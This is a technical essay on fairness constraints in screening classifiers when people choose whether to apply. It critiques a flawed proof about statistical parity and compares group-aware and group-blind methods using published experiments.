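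All of this assumes that the firm has p. Usually it has only a file of past applicants, with outcomes for those it accepted. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that self-selection may help explain why existing data are biased. If they are right, the p in their constraint will often be a distribution induced by an earlier classifier.

The proof above then applies to p as well. Suppose the firm in the example used its strategic classifier all last year, so its records contain nobody from A. A regulator now requires parity on the training data, a rule meant to be safe from manipulation. But z is constant in those data, so every classifier satisfies the rule, including the one that keeps A from applying.

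Less extreme gaps in the data also cause problems. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study what happens when someone corrects a classifier for fairness on incomplete data and then uses it on a wider population. For example, a lender might have approved only the safest-looking people in one group but taken more chances on another. The people from the first group who repaid their loans would then have unusually high scores. A cut-off that accepts 70% of them would accept a smaller share of all the group's good borrowers, because those the lender never approved tend to have lower scores. Kallus and Zhou prove that under conditions of this kind, the corrected classifier disadvantages the same group that the earlier decisions did.

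They also tried this on New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict whether a person the police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon was innocent, and set the cut-offs so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then estimated the rates for the city's whole population. The rate was still 11% for white people, but it was 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

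These results concern equal opportunity and equalised odds, which use outcomes. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the same problem affects statistical parity, which does not use outcomes. The firm can measure the selection rate only among group members who are in its records. This generally differs from the rate for the whole group, because the features that got people into the records also affect the prediction.

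Suppose all 1,000 members of B applied in the past, but only the 400 strongest of A's 1,000 members did. A classifier that accepts 30% of past applicants in each group accepts 300 people from B and 120 from A. If the other 600 members of A all score below the cut-off, the selection rate for the whole of A is 12%, compared with 30% for B.

The differences can be large. Goel and colleagues ran a method designed to achieve statistical parity on two standard datasets with records missing. On US census data, the gap in selection rates was 4 points in training and 11 points in testing. On the COMPAS data about defendants, a 2-point gap in training became a 27-point gap in the opposite direction. Selection bias is also common. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 benchmark datasets used in fairness research and judged that 85% of them had some form of it.

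I think this is the most serious practical objection to parity on p, although it doesn't touch the argument for preferring p in principle.

### Data on people who never applied

What a firm would need follows from the formula for the selection rate,

r_z = Σ_x f(x) · P(x | z),

where P(x | z) is the share of group z that has features x. The firm knows f. It does not need to know who is qualified, but it does need the features of a representative sample of each group, including people who never applied. Knowing how large each group is won't do. Goel and colleagues prove that if past decisions depended on people's features, no amount of data from those decisions can reveal how features and groups are distributed in the population. Someone has to collect that information separately.

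With such a sample, the rest is fairly easy. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) describes a way to estimate selection rates in a new population from records without outcomes, and to use those estimates to choose each group's cut-off. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, leave statistical parity out of their study of missing outcomes because a decision-maker can estimate it directly. But they assume that the decision-maker sees everyone's features, whereas a bank sees only those of people who apply, including the applicants it turns down.

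Some features don't exist until a person applies, such as the contents of a recommendation letter, an example from Horowitz and colleagues. A classifier that uses the letter has no defined output for someone who never asked for a letter, so the firm would have to guess what it would have contained or define parity using only the features that everyone has.

Kallus and Zhou had to make a guess of this sort in New York. Census data told them how many people of each race lived in each police precinct, but the model also used sex, the place of the stop and 30 indicators of why the police were suspicious. They assumed that within each race and precinct, these other features had the same distribution in the records as in the population. An employer could probably find out the ages and occupations of people who might apply, but it would have to make a similar assumption about whatever it normally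 learns from application forms.

### Missing outcomes

A firm can measure parity without outcome data, but it needs that data to train an accurate classifier and to calculate the precision that candidates rely on.

Kallus and Zhou partly remedy this by giving some records more weight. If only a quarter of people with certain features are in the data, each of their records counts four times. This requires the sample of features just described and two further conditions. First, people with the same features must be equally likely to be qualified whether or not they are in the data. This can fail when people choose whether to apply, as Kallus and Zhou acknowledge, because the borrowers who never apply may be the ones with better offers elsewhere. Second, the data must include some records from each group, so the method cannot correct for A if nobody in A applied last year.

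Lenders have long had methods to account for the applicants they rejected. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes "reject inference", which fills in these applicants' missing outcomes, for example by extrapolating from accepted ones. The alternative is to treat the accepted applicants as the whole population.

Retraining a model only on the outcomes of people it accepted can go badly wrong, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show with a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Everybody is qualified, but nine-tenths of people have a feature equal to −1 and the rest have it equal to 1. The model multiplies the feature by a weight between zero and some maximum, and accepts people whose result is not negative. If it were trained on outcomes for everyone, the best weight would be zero, and it would accept everyone.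 If it starts from any positive weight, it accepts only the one-tenth whose feature is 1. They are all qualified, so retraining moves the weight to the maximum, and the model never gets outcomes for the others. This happens even though nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

A firm can learn more by accepting some people it is unsure about. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested this idea with data on applicants for professional jobs at a large US company. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of those whom the company's recruiters chose to interview. An ordinary model trained on past interviews would have cut this share to 4.2%, while a model that favoured applicants whose prospects were uncertain would have raised it to 24.3%. They estimate that the company would have hired 27% of the people the second model selected, compared with 32% for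 the ordinary model and 10% for the recruiters.

This is encouraging for groups that apply in small numbers, since a firm may be able to fill the gaps in its data at little cost. It is less helpful for a group that has stopped applying, because the firm can only take a chance on people who apply.

### Who could apply

Even with perfect data, someone has to decide who counts as able to apply. In the example, the classifier that satisfies parity on p accepts 300 of A's 1,000 members. Suppose an auditor decides that p should also include 1,000 members of A who have no relevant training, all of whom the classifier would reject. A's selection rate drops from 30% to 15%, and the classifier no longer satisfies parity, although it hasn't changed. Conversely, a firm could raise a group's selection rate by arguing for a narrower definition that leaves out people it rejects.

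Fawkes and colleagues think that no general rule can determine the reference population, because the right choice depends on what the model is for and where the firm will use it. They ask practitioners to state which population they have chosen and why. For parity on p, the firm can't make that choice, because the whole reason for using p is that the firm doesn't choose who is in it.

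## Whether that constraint restrains a learner that uses group membership

A learner with group offsets can keep a group from applying by rejecting everyone in it or by accepting everyone in it. Parity on p, the population of everyone who could apply, blocks both methods because a learner that rejects or accepts everyone in group A must do the same for group B.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the constraint also prevents the learner from singling out whichever group is easiest to classify. According to their Proposition 6, if a classifier satisfies parity on p and some group applies, then every group with an equal or higher base rate also applies. The learner could then choose only the lowest base rate at which groups apply.

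That result would restrain the learner, but its proof contains an error. A learner that takes group membership as an input can satisfy parity on p exactly and still determine which group applies.

### The proof of Proposition 6

The proposition depends on a formula for each group's precision,

prc_z = prc · μ_z / μ,

where prc and μ are the precision and base rate for the whole population. If the formula were right, a group with twice the base rate would have twice the precision. A group would apply whenever prc is at least c · μ / μ_z, which Horowitz and colleagues interpret as an effective application cost that is lower for groups with high base rates. Their proposal to subsidise applicants from groups with low base rates uses the same formula.

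The proof starts from Bayes' theorem:

prc_z = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z) · μ_z / P(ŷ = 1 | z).

The first factor is the group's true positive rate, and the denominator is its selection rate. Under parity all groups have the same selection rate, so the proof correctly replaces P(ŷ = 1 | z) with P(ŷ = 1). It also replaces P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z) with P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1), again on the grounds that ŷ is independent of z. This gives

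prc_z = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1) · μ_z / P(ŷ = 1).

By Bayes' theorem for the whole population, P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1) / P(ŷ = 1) equals prc / μ, which completes the formula. Finally, if μ_z is at least μ_z′, then prc_z is at least prc_z′, so z applies whenever z′ does.

Replacing P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z) with P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1) is an error because it assumes that every group has the same true positive rate, which is a separate condition called equal opportunity. Parity makes ŷ independent of z in the population as a whole, but ŷ can still depend on z among qualified people. If parity implied independence among the qualified, the same reasoning would imply it among the unqualified, and every classifier that satisfied parity would also satisfy equalised odds. When base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both only if it accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would.

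Without that step, the proof gives

prc_z = μ_z · TPR_z / r,

where r is the common selection rate. Under parity, then, groups apply in order of μ_z · TPR_z, the share of the group that is both qualified and accepted. The learner can't change μ_z, but it can change TPR_z.

The paper's formula does give correct figures for the bank's classifier in the first table, which has equal selection rates and a true positive rate of 70% in both groups. Overall precision there is 64% and the overall base rate is 27.5%, so the formula gives 78% for experienced workers and 23% for young ones.

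### Equal rates with unequal precision

In the example with two groups of 1,000, half of A and 30% of B are qualified, and the test costs 0.7 of the value of the job. Suppose the firm accepts the same 300 people in B as before, 285 of them qualified, but picks 300 people from A at random, about 150 of them qualified. The table compares this classifier with the one that accepts the best 300 people in each group.

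| | Best 300 in each group | Random 300 in A, best 300 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in A (qualified) | 300 (276) | 300 (150) |
| Accepted in B (qualified) | 300 (285) | 300 (285) |
| Selection rates on p (A, B) | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Actual precision (A, B) | 92%, 95% | 50%, 95% |
| Precision from the formula (A, B) | 117%, 70% | 91%, 54% |
| Who applies | Both groups | B only |
| Accuracy among applicants | 86.1% | 97% |

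Both classifiers satisfy parity on p. When the firm picks from A at random, B applies and A does not, although A has the higher base rate. Of the 600 people the firm accepts, 435 are qualified, so overall precision is 0.725. The overall base rate is 0.4. Multiplying 0.725 by 0.5/0.4 gives 0.906 for A, and multiplying it by 0.3/0.4 gives 0.544 for B, so the formula wrongly predicts that A would apply and B would not.

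The formula also gives an impossible result for the other classifier, a precision of 117%. With this classifier, the order can fail even though the firm selects carefully. The firm picks the most promising people in both groups, but its features are more informative about B, so B has slightly higher precision. If the test cost 0.93 of the value of the job, members of B would apply and members of A would not.

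As of January 2026, the paper's page in the conference proceedings listed no correction. The paper's experiments also don't show whether the constraint restrains a learner that uses group membership, because the classifier that Horowitz and colleagues trained for parity does not take z as an input.

### Why the constraint can cost the firm nothing

The firm is 97% accurate when it picks from A at random, the same as with no fairness rule. It has no reason to switch to the classifier that attracts both groups, which would be 11 percentage points less accurate.

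The same result holds whenever every base rate is below c and the learner can use a separate rule for each group. The learner can find the group on which it would be most accurate while still attracting applicants, and train on that group alone. If the resulting classifier accepts a share r of the group, the learner can accept the same share of every other group at random. Precision in each of those groups then equals the base rate, which is below c, so nobody in them applies. Selection rates are equal across groups, and the learner is as accurate as it would be without the constraint.

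The random choice can use any feature unrelated to being qualified instead of an actual lottery. For example, accepting the members of A born in the first 110 days of the year would select about 30% of them.

A simple model can do this too. In Horowitz and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 people, the strategic classifier uses only the feature that is uninformative in the larger group, and it accepts about 30% of the smaller group. With a suitable offset, it also accepts 30% of the larger group. Parity then holds on p, but the group with a 70% base rate still does not apply, while the group with a 30% base rate does. The paper proves Proposition 5 for the linear family that includes this classifier.

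A learner with more flexible rules can also keep out a group whose base rate is above c. In the variant of the example where 80% of A is qualified, accurate screening of A rejects 200 people, of whom 50 are qualified. The firm could instead accept those 200 and 100 chosen at random from the other 800. About 144 of these 300 people would be qualified, so precision would be 48% and A would not apply. This works only because the common selection rate is low. At a rate of 70%, the firm would have to accept 700 people from A. At most 200 of them would be unqualified, so precision would be at least 71% and A would apply whichever people the firm chose.

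### Accepting the wrong people at no cost

The counterexample is a version of the objection by Dwork and colleagues that parity permits accepting the wrong members of a group. In their examples, the firm has to deal with the people it accepts. A lender loses money on bad borrowers, for instance, which limits how many it will deliberately approve. Self-selection removes this limit. The 150 unqualified people whom the firm would accept from A never apply, because A's published precision deters them. The firm doesn't test them and they don't count in its induced accuracy, so it can select as badly as it likes from a group that it expects not to apply.

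The same thing can happen by accident when a firm has few records of A. An engineer who adjusts A's cut-off to equalise selection rates may then select from A almost at random, as in the table. If precision in A is below c, nobody in A applies, and the firm still has few records of A the following year.

Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar people should have similar chances. This condition would rule out the random selection, because the firm gives a very promising member of A a 30% chance and an equally promising member of B a near-certain one.

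But "Fairness Through Awareness" proves that treating similar people similarly guarantees equal selection rates only if the two groups are close in earthmover distance. This distance measures how far one would have to shift the members of one group to reproduce the distribution of the other. A group in which half the people are qualified and one in which 30% are may well be too far apart. The condition also needs a measure of similarity that everyone accepts, and the paper describes justifying the assumption that one is available as among the most challenging parts of its approach.

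### Adding equal opportunity

Proposition 6 becomes true if the classifier must satisfy equal opportunity on p as well as parity. All groups then have the same true positive rate, so the base rate μ_z is the only term in prc_z = μ_z · TPR / r that differs between groups, and groups apply in order of base rate.

Equal opportunity alone would not be enough to restrain the firm. The firm accepts 95% of the qualified people in B, so it could accept 95% of A at random and satisfy equal opportunity exactly. Precision in A would be 50%, and people in A would not apply. The firm can control a group's precision by varying either the group's true positive rate, which parity allows, or its false positive rate, which equal opportunity allows.

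Requiring both conditions has a drawback for groups with low base rates. The ratio of two groups' precisions must equal the ratio of their base rates, so

prc_B = prc_A · μ_B / μ_A ≤ μ_B / μ_A = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

B can therefore never apply when c is 0.7, however well the firm can identify qualified people. Suppose the firm could identify them perfectly and accepted 300 of A's 500 qualified members, or 60%. Equal opportunity would require it to accept 60% of B's 300 qualified members, or 180 people. To satisfy parity as well, it would have to accept 300 people from B, so the other 120 would have to be unqualified.

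More generally, a group never applies under these two conditions if its base rate divided by the highest base rate is below c. For the bank's young workers, precision is at most 10/33, or about 30%, so at c = 0.5 they would not apply under any classifier that meets both conditions.

The original proof is mistaken, and parity alone does not impose this limit. That is why B could apply with 95% precision when the firm accepted the best 300 people in each group. Parity on p therefore protects A less than the proposition states, but it also lets B apply in cases where the formula would exclude it.

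### Equalised odds as a substitute for parity

Equalised odds on p also restores the order, without the limit on precision. If every group has the same TPR and the same FPR, dividing the top and bottom of the expression for precision by μ_z · TPR gives

prc_z = 1 / (1 + (FPR / TPR) · (1 − μ_z) / μ_z).

When the false positive rate is above zero, precision rises with the base rate, so groups again apply in order of base rate. But when the false positive rate is close to zero, precision is close to 100% in every group, even those with low base rates. A firm that can avoid false positives can therefore attract everyone. A near-zero false positive rate has to replace parity as the condition, because the two conflict when base rates differ.

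Rearranging the formula shows when a group applies:

FPR / TPR ≤ ((1 − c) / c) · μ_z / (1 − μ_z).

At c = 0.7, A applies if the false positive rate is at most 43% of the true positive rate, and B applies if it is at most 18%.

Equalised odds makes the firm's accuracy on B depend on how well it can classify A. The most accurate classifier for A has a TPR of 82% and an FPR of 18%, and the firm must match these rates in B, where it could do much better. Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust a classifier in this way after training, by randomising some decisions. Here the firm could accept each of the 300 people it prefers in B with a probability of about 85%, and each of the other 700 with a probability of about 17%. It would accept about 372 people from B, 246 of them qualified.

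Making a good classifier worse changes the firm's incentives. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in their criterion because poor classification hurts the decision-maker, who can respond by finding better features. Under equalised odds, the firm in the example can improve only by getting better information about A. Parity alone gives it no reason to do so, because it reaches 97% accuracy by ignoring A.

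### Dropping groups from the bottom

Even when groups apply in order of base rate, the learner can choose where applications stop. The next table gives the firm's most accurate option under each constraint, assuming it can use the classifiers already described and random mixtures of them.

| Constraint on p | Accepted in A (qualified) | Accepted in B (qualified) | Who applies | Accuracy among applicants |
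|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (500) | 300 (285) | B only | 97% |
| Parity | 300 (150) | 300 (285) | B only | 97% |
| Equal opportunity | 950 (475) | 300 (285) | B only | 97% |
| Parity and equal opportunity | 500 (410) | 500 (246) | A only | 82% |
| Equalised odds | 500 (410) | 372 (246) | A only | 82% |

The constraints in the last two rows do restrain the learner. It loses 15 percentage points of accuracy and can no longer recruit from B while keeping A away, but members of B now choose not to apply.

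With parity and equal opportunity together, B could not have applied anyway. Under equalised odds, the firm could attract both groups by using a stricter cut-off. If it accepted only the best 300 people in A, the TPR would be 55% and the FPR about 5%. At the same rates in B, precision would be 83%, so both groups would apply, but the firm's accuracy would be only 79%. By mixing the stricter and looser cut-offs, it could keep both groups and raise accuracy to 81%. With A alone, accuracy is 82%, so the firm gives up B to gain one percentage point.

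An order by base rate therefore protects the groups with the highest base rates. It guarantees that A applies whenever B does, with no similar guarantee for B. If B's base rate is low because its members had worse schools or less access to training, the order carries that disadvantage over into who applies. In this example, firms hire more people when the order holds (410 instead of 285), but none of them come from B.

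Unlike parity alone, both repairs need reliable labels, including labels for people who never applied. Without them, an auditor cannot distinguish the classifier that attracts both groups from the one that picks 300 members of A at random.

### When the rule permits a small difference

Practical versions of parity allow some difference between selection rates, so a learner can again exclude a group by rejecting all its applicants. If the rule permits a difference of ε, one group's rate can be zero whenever no other group's rate is above ε.

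Suppose the job is specialised and only 5% of each group is qualified. The firm's best classifier for B accepts 50 of the group's 1,000 members, of whom 45 are qualified, and is 99% accurate. If the rule permits a difference of five percentage points, the firm can reject all 1,000 members of A and still comply. No one in A will then apply, given the earlier assumption that people don't apply when they are certain to fail.

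Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2021), in *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models*, found the same loophole in a different setting. In their model, applicants arrive one at a time instead of choosing whether to apply, and the firm accepts the first person whose score reaches the cut-off for their group. The firm can wait indefinitely, so it loses nothing by setting very high cut-offs.

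They prove that the firm can do best by accepting only the top scorers from one group and nobody from the other if two conditions hold. First, raising either cut-off must make the person selected more likely to be qualified. Second, the share of each group with the top score must be no larger than the permitted difference. They prove the result for equal opportunity and restate it for statistical parity.

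They then applied these rules to US credit scores for 133,165 white people and 18,274 Black people. The table shows the chance that the single place goes to a qualified person from each group. In the version with a time limit, the chance of filling the place within 100 applicants had to be at least one half.

| Rule | White, Black (no time limit) | White, Black (time limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Parity within 1 percentage point | 99.0%, 0% | 97.6%, 1.3% |
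| Parity within 0.1 points | 99.0%, 0% | 87.3%, 11.5% |
| Equal selection within 0.1 points | 48.3%, 48.3% | 48.3%, 48.3% |

The zeros for Black applicants come from the difference in selection rates that the rule permits. Khalili and colleagues attribute the low figures to Black applicants being only 12% of the pool. That explains why parity doesn't give them half the places, but under exact parity they would still get about 12%, close to the 11.5% in the table. The firm needs to accept only about 0.7% of applicants to meet the time limit, so a rule that permits a one-point difference barely constrains it. A rule that permits only 0.1 points does constrain the firm at that rate, but without a time limit the firm can lower its selection rates until that rule barely constrains it too.

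Their own criterion, equal selection, requires that a place be as likely to go to a qualified person from one group as to a qualified person from the other. In this case, with the time limit, it lowers the chance that the person selected is qualified only from about 99% to 97%. They warn that it may not suit other settings. It also would not stop a firm from using self-selection. In the two-group example, accepting 570 members of A at random would yield 285 qualified people, the same number as in B, but precision in A would be 50%, so members of A would not apply.

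A ratio rule closes the rejection loophole, because no group's acceptance rate can be zero unless the firm rejects everyone. Under the four-fifths rule, the firm with the specialised job would have to accept at least 40 people from A. Emelianov et al. (2021) study the γ-rule, which generalises the four-fifths rule and includes exact parity. They apply it to selection when the firm's estimates of quality are noisier for one group than for another, as they are for A. A firm that knows this and picks the people with the highest expected quality selects too few from the group with noisier estimates.

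However, ratio rules don't prevent random selection. The firm could pick its 40 people from A at random, and only about two of them would be qualified, a precision of 5%. The firm would still comply with the rule, and people in A would still not apply.

It also matters whether the rule works in both directions. Hardt and colleagues note that one formal version of the 80% rule limits how far the protected group's selection rate can fall below the other group's, but not how far it can rise above it. If A were the protected group, the firm could go back to accepting all 1,000 of A's members and still pass the test, even though A's selection rate would be more than three times B's. Nobody in A would then apply.

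## Training with group labels but predicting without them

A firm can choose the best people in B and pick from A at random only if it knows who belongs to which group. Withholding group membership, z, from the classifier might therefore prevent this. Horowitz and colleagues used z to train their parity classifier, but the finished classifier did not take z as an input.

### Three uses of group labels

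A firm can leave z out of both training and prediction. It can also use z in training, to check and correct selection rates, and then predict without it. Or it can use z at both stages, for example by giving each group its own cut-off. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call methods of the second kind "disparate learning processes".

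Leaving the group label z out of both training and prediction does not produce parity. Lipton and colleagues simulated a firm that had always hired on work experience alone. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had five, so the firm hired men at a much higher rate without considering sex. A classifier trained on its records would do the same.

Correcting a difference in acceptance rates between groups requires group labels. Suppose a classifier accepts 300 of 1,000 people and the records don't show their groups. The 300 could be 30% of each group or could all come from one group, and the records would look the same. The only rules certain to satisfy parity without group data are those that ignore people's features, such as a lottery. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that needs group labels only in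 training, and leaves training without them as an open problem. The method of Chzhen and colleagues also needs records with group labels, to train a model that estimates people's groups.

### Reordering people within a group

Lipton and colleagues added hair length to their simulated firm's data. It had played no part in past hiring but was longer on average among women. They then trained a group-blind classifier with an existing method for reducing differences in selection rates. The classifier hired men and women at nearly equal rates by favouring people with long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got because their hair was short, while some long-haired men gained jobs.

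Lipton and colleagues admit that few employers would knowingly use hair length as an input to a classifier. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives a more realistic case, in which a method of this type favours applicants from sub-fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those from male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. The method is meant to help women, but it makes a woman who wants to study machine learning worse off.

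Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, show that this is more than a flaw in one method. For two groups, they prove that the most accurate group-blind classifier that satisfies parity accepts a person with features x when

η(x) ≥ 1/2 + κ · Δ(x), where Δ(x) = P(z = 1 | x) / π_1 − P(z = 2 | x) / π_2.

Here η(x) is the probability that someone with features x is qualified, π_1 and π_2 are the groups' shares of the population, and κ is a constant chosen to make the selection rates equal. The cut-off therefore depends on which group a person probably belongs to.

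For example, suppose men are group 1, the groups are equally large and κ is 0.1. The cut-off is then 66% for someone whose features suggest a 90% chance of being a man, and 34% for someone whose features suggest a 10% chance. A woman with "male" features and a 60% chance of being qualified is rejected, while a woman with "female" features and a 40% chance is accepted. Divol and Gaucher prove that such reversals happen whenever features never reveal a person's group with certainty and the constraint causes both new acceptances and new rejections.

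### What separate cut-offs achieve

A classifier that takes z as an input can avoid these reversals. For given selection rates, accuracy is highest when the firm accepts the people in each group who are most likely to be qualified, because replacing any of them with someone from the same group who is less likely to be qualified adds expected errors. Lipton and colleagues prove that using a separate cut-off for each group achieves this accuracy, and that a group-blind classifier with the same selection rates is less accurate unless it accepts the same people.

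They compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% is parity. In each row, the separate cut-offs are as accurate as the group-blind classifier.

| Dataset and groups | No constraint | Group-blind, constrained | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Credit default, by sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
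| Employee turnover, by marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer turnover, by marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |
| Bank marketing, by marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |

The constrained method relies on an approximation, which may explain why it made two of the ratios worse. Another group-blind classifier could therefore do better.

Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The group-blind method raised the ratio of selection rates from 71% to at most 78%. Separate cut-offs could raise it to about 100% while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. The group-blind method also changed 43 applicants from accepted to rejected, including five women whose other features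 resembled those of men.

The proof assumes that the firm knows each person's true probability of being qualified. In practice it has only estimates, and adjusting the cut-offs of a poor model may not give the best result. Agarwal and colleagues found that adjusting a trained classifier separately for each group removed the gap in selection rates but sometimes caused more errors than their own method. (For a fair comparison, they let every method use z at prediction time in those experiments.)

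Separate cut-offs also help when people choose whether to apply, because accepting the most promising members of a group gives the highest possible precision for a given selection rate. In the example with two groups of 1,000, the best 300 people in A have a precision of 92%. Suppose a group-blind classifier replaced a typical 100 of them with people from the bottom half of the group, of whom 18% are qualified. Precision would fall to 67%, and at c = 0.7 nobody in A would apply. A rule against using z could therefore discourage a group from applying even when the firm was not trying to exclude it.

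### How far group-blindness closes the loophole

A firm that wants to exclude A may still be able to do so without z. If the other features reveal group membership exactly, so that z = g(x) for some function g, the firm can rewrite any group-aware classifier f(x, z) as f(x, g(x)). Lipton and colleagues make this point about the law, but it also applies to self-selection. The firm can work out who is in A, pick from A at random and satisfy parity as before.

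Even features that reveal groups imperfectly can let a firm satisfy parity while selecting carefully mostly in one group. Suppose a single rule that ignores groups would accept the best 300 people, or 30%, in each group. The firm knows each person's neighbourhood, which matches their group 90% of the time and, within each group, is unrelated to whether they are qualified. The firm applies this rule only in neighbourhoods associated with B, and accepts 30% of everyone else at random. Both methods accept 30% of each group, so parity holds on p, the population of everyone who could apply.

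| Neighbourhood matches group | Precision in A | Precision in B | Who applies at c = 0.7 | Accuracy among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 50% | 95% | B only | 97% |
| 90% | 54% | 89% | B only | 93% |
| 75% | 61% | 79% | B only | 87% |
| 60% | 67% | 69% | Nobody | None |

If the firm used the careful rule for everyone, both groups would apply and its decisions would be 86% accurate. Excluding A therefore still improves accuracy when neighbourhood indicates the wrong group for a quarter of people, but only by about one percentage point. When neighbourhood is wrong for 40%, the firm makes so many careless decisions in B that B stops applying too.

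Withholding z therefore weakens the firm's control over who applies, by an amount that depends on the other features. Lipton and colleagues warn that group-blind methods give practitioners an incentive to add features that predict group membership, even if those features don't help predict who is qualified. A firm that wanted to control who applies would have another reason to add them.

### Why firms use group-blind classifiers anyway

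The main argument for training with z but predicting without it is legal. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employment decisions that discriminate on characteristics such as race and sex. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, point to a 1991 amendment that prohibits different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action. Lipton and colleagues recommend such separate cut-offs for accuracy. A group-blind classifier instead applies the same formula to everyone. Lipton and colleagues compare this approach to designing a fair test in advance, which they consider consistent with the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

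Another reason to predict without group labels is that a firm may have them for its training records, perhaps from a survey, but not for each new applicant. Where neither reason applies, group-aware methods offer more control. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) randomises between separate cut-offs for each group and achieves approximate parity, equalised odds and equal precision at once on two standard datasets. Exactly equal precision on p would mean that either every group applied or none did.

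Lohaus and colleagues doubt that courts should judge a classifier by its inputs rather than its behavior, as the legal argument assumes they will. They trained neural networks on photographs of faces to predict attributes such as whether someone was smiling, with a penalty for unequal selection rates. The networks did not receive the protected attribute as an input. Yet in 71 of 72 experiments, a stronger penalty tended to make that attribute easier to recover from the network's internal state. In one case, a simple classifier could identify a person's sex from that state with 98% accuracy.

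The researchers then built a model that closely reproduced the networks' decisions from two outputs, one for the task and one for the person's apparent sex. For the fairest network, switching the apparent sex changed about 30% of decisions, whereas retraining from a different random starting point changed about 7%. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that such networks treat people differently by sex and are likely to be unlawful in many US settings. They don't extend this conclusion to every method or dataset, and they note that EU law allows more latitude. Their results still weaken the claim that a group-blind classifier avoids the legal problem of using z.

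### Enforcing parity during training

Agarwal and colleagues' method pursues parity by adjusting the losses that a learner minimizes. Ordinarily, each error has a loss of 1 and each correct decision has a loss of 0. If the learner accepts too many people from A and too few from B, the method raises the loss for accepting anyone in A and lowers it for accepting anyone in B. With equally large groups and an adjustment of 0.1, accepting an unqualified person has a loss of 1.1 in A and 0.9 in B. The learner trains again with these losses, the method updates the adjustments according to the remaining gap, and the process repeats. The final classifier chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

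The learner takes only features and costs as input, so its classifiers can predict without the group label z. When people from both groups have the same features, their charges partly cancel out. This is why the cut-off in Divol and Gaucher's formula depends on a person's likely group.

With enough data, the method comes close to the lowest error that any random mixture of the available classifiers can achieve under the constraint. The guarantee on selection rates is weaker for groups with few records. It also includes a tolerance that is easy to misread. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of reference sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes a version in the software package AIF360 where the gap between two groups can be up to twice the bound the user sets, so a bound of five percentage points permits a gap of ten.

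Horowitz and colleagues mention this method but use a simpler one, which fits their gradient-based training. They add a penalty to the learner's objective:

(1/K) · Σ_z (E[ỹ | z] − E[ỹ])²,

where K is the number of groups and ỹ is a soft score between 0 and 1. The classifier accepts a person whose soft score is above 0.5. The penalty is zero when every group has the same average soft score, which does not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.4, while half of another group scores 0.7 and the other half 0.1. Both averages are 0.4, but the classifier accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second.

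Horowitz and colleagues set the penalty's weight high enough to make the average scores reasonably close. Their results tables do not give the final selection rates, so it is unclear how close the classifiers came to parity. Lohaus and colleagues' experiments give some reason for doubt, because a very similar penalty failed on seven of eight tasks when it was required to cut the gap in selection rates by 80%.

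### The adult and bank experiments

Horowitz and colleagues tested their learners on two public datasets. The adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census. Its groups are four racial categories, and a person counts as qualified if they earned more than $50,000. The bank dataset records a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns. Its groups are ten types of job, and a person counts as qualified if they subscribed to a term deposit.

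The researchers removed three-quarters of the white people from the adult dataset to make its groups less unequal, and 30% of the unqualified people from the bank dataset because learners sometimes rejected everyone. The resulting base rates were 24% for adult and 16% for bank. All classifiers were linear, and the results are averages over ten random splits into training and test data. Nobody in the data decided whether to apply, so the researchers simulated those decisions.

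The first table shows results for adult at c = 0.7, and the second shows results for bank. The match to base rates is r², the squared correlation between the groups' ranking by precision and their ranking by base rate.

| Learner (adult) | Accuracy among applicants | Groups applying, of 4 | Match to base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 85.2% | 3.0 | 0.219 |
| Threshold-tuning | 87.4% | 2.1 | 0.135 |
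| Strategic, with z | 91.1% | 1.1 | 0.076 |
| Strategic, without z | 86.0% | 2.5 | 0.244 |
| Strategic, without z, parity penalty | 86.5% | 0.6 | 0.85 |

| Learner (bank) | Accuracy among applicants | Groups applying, of 10 | Match to base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 80.9% | 5.4 | 0.066 |
| Threshold-tuning | 90.0% | 1.5 | 0.068 |
| Strategic, with z | 90.1% | 1.8 | 0.177 |
| Strategic, without z | 87.9% | 6.7 | 0.170 |
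| Strategic, without z, parity penalty | 87.3% | 0.9 | 0.343 |

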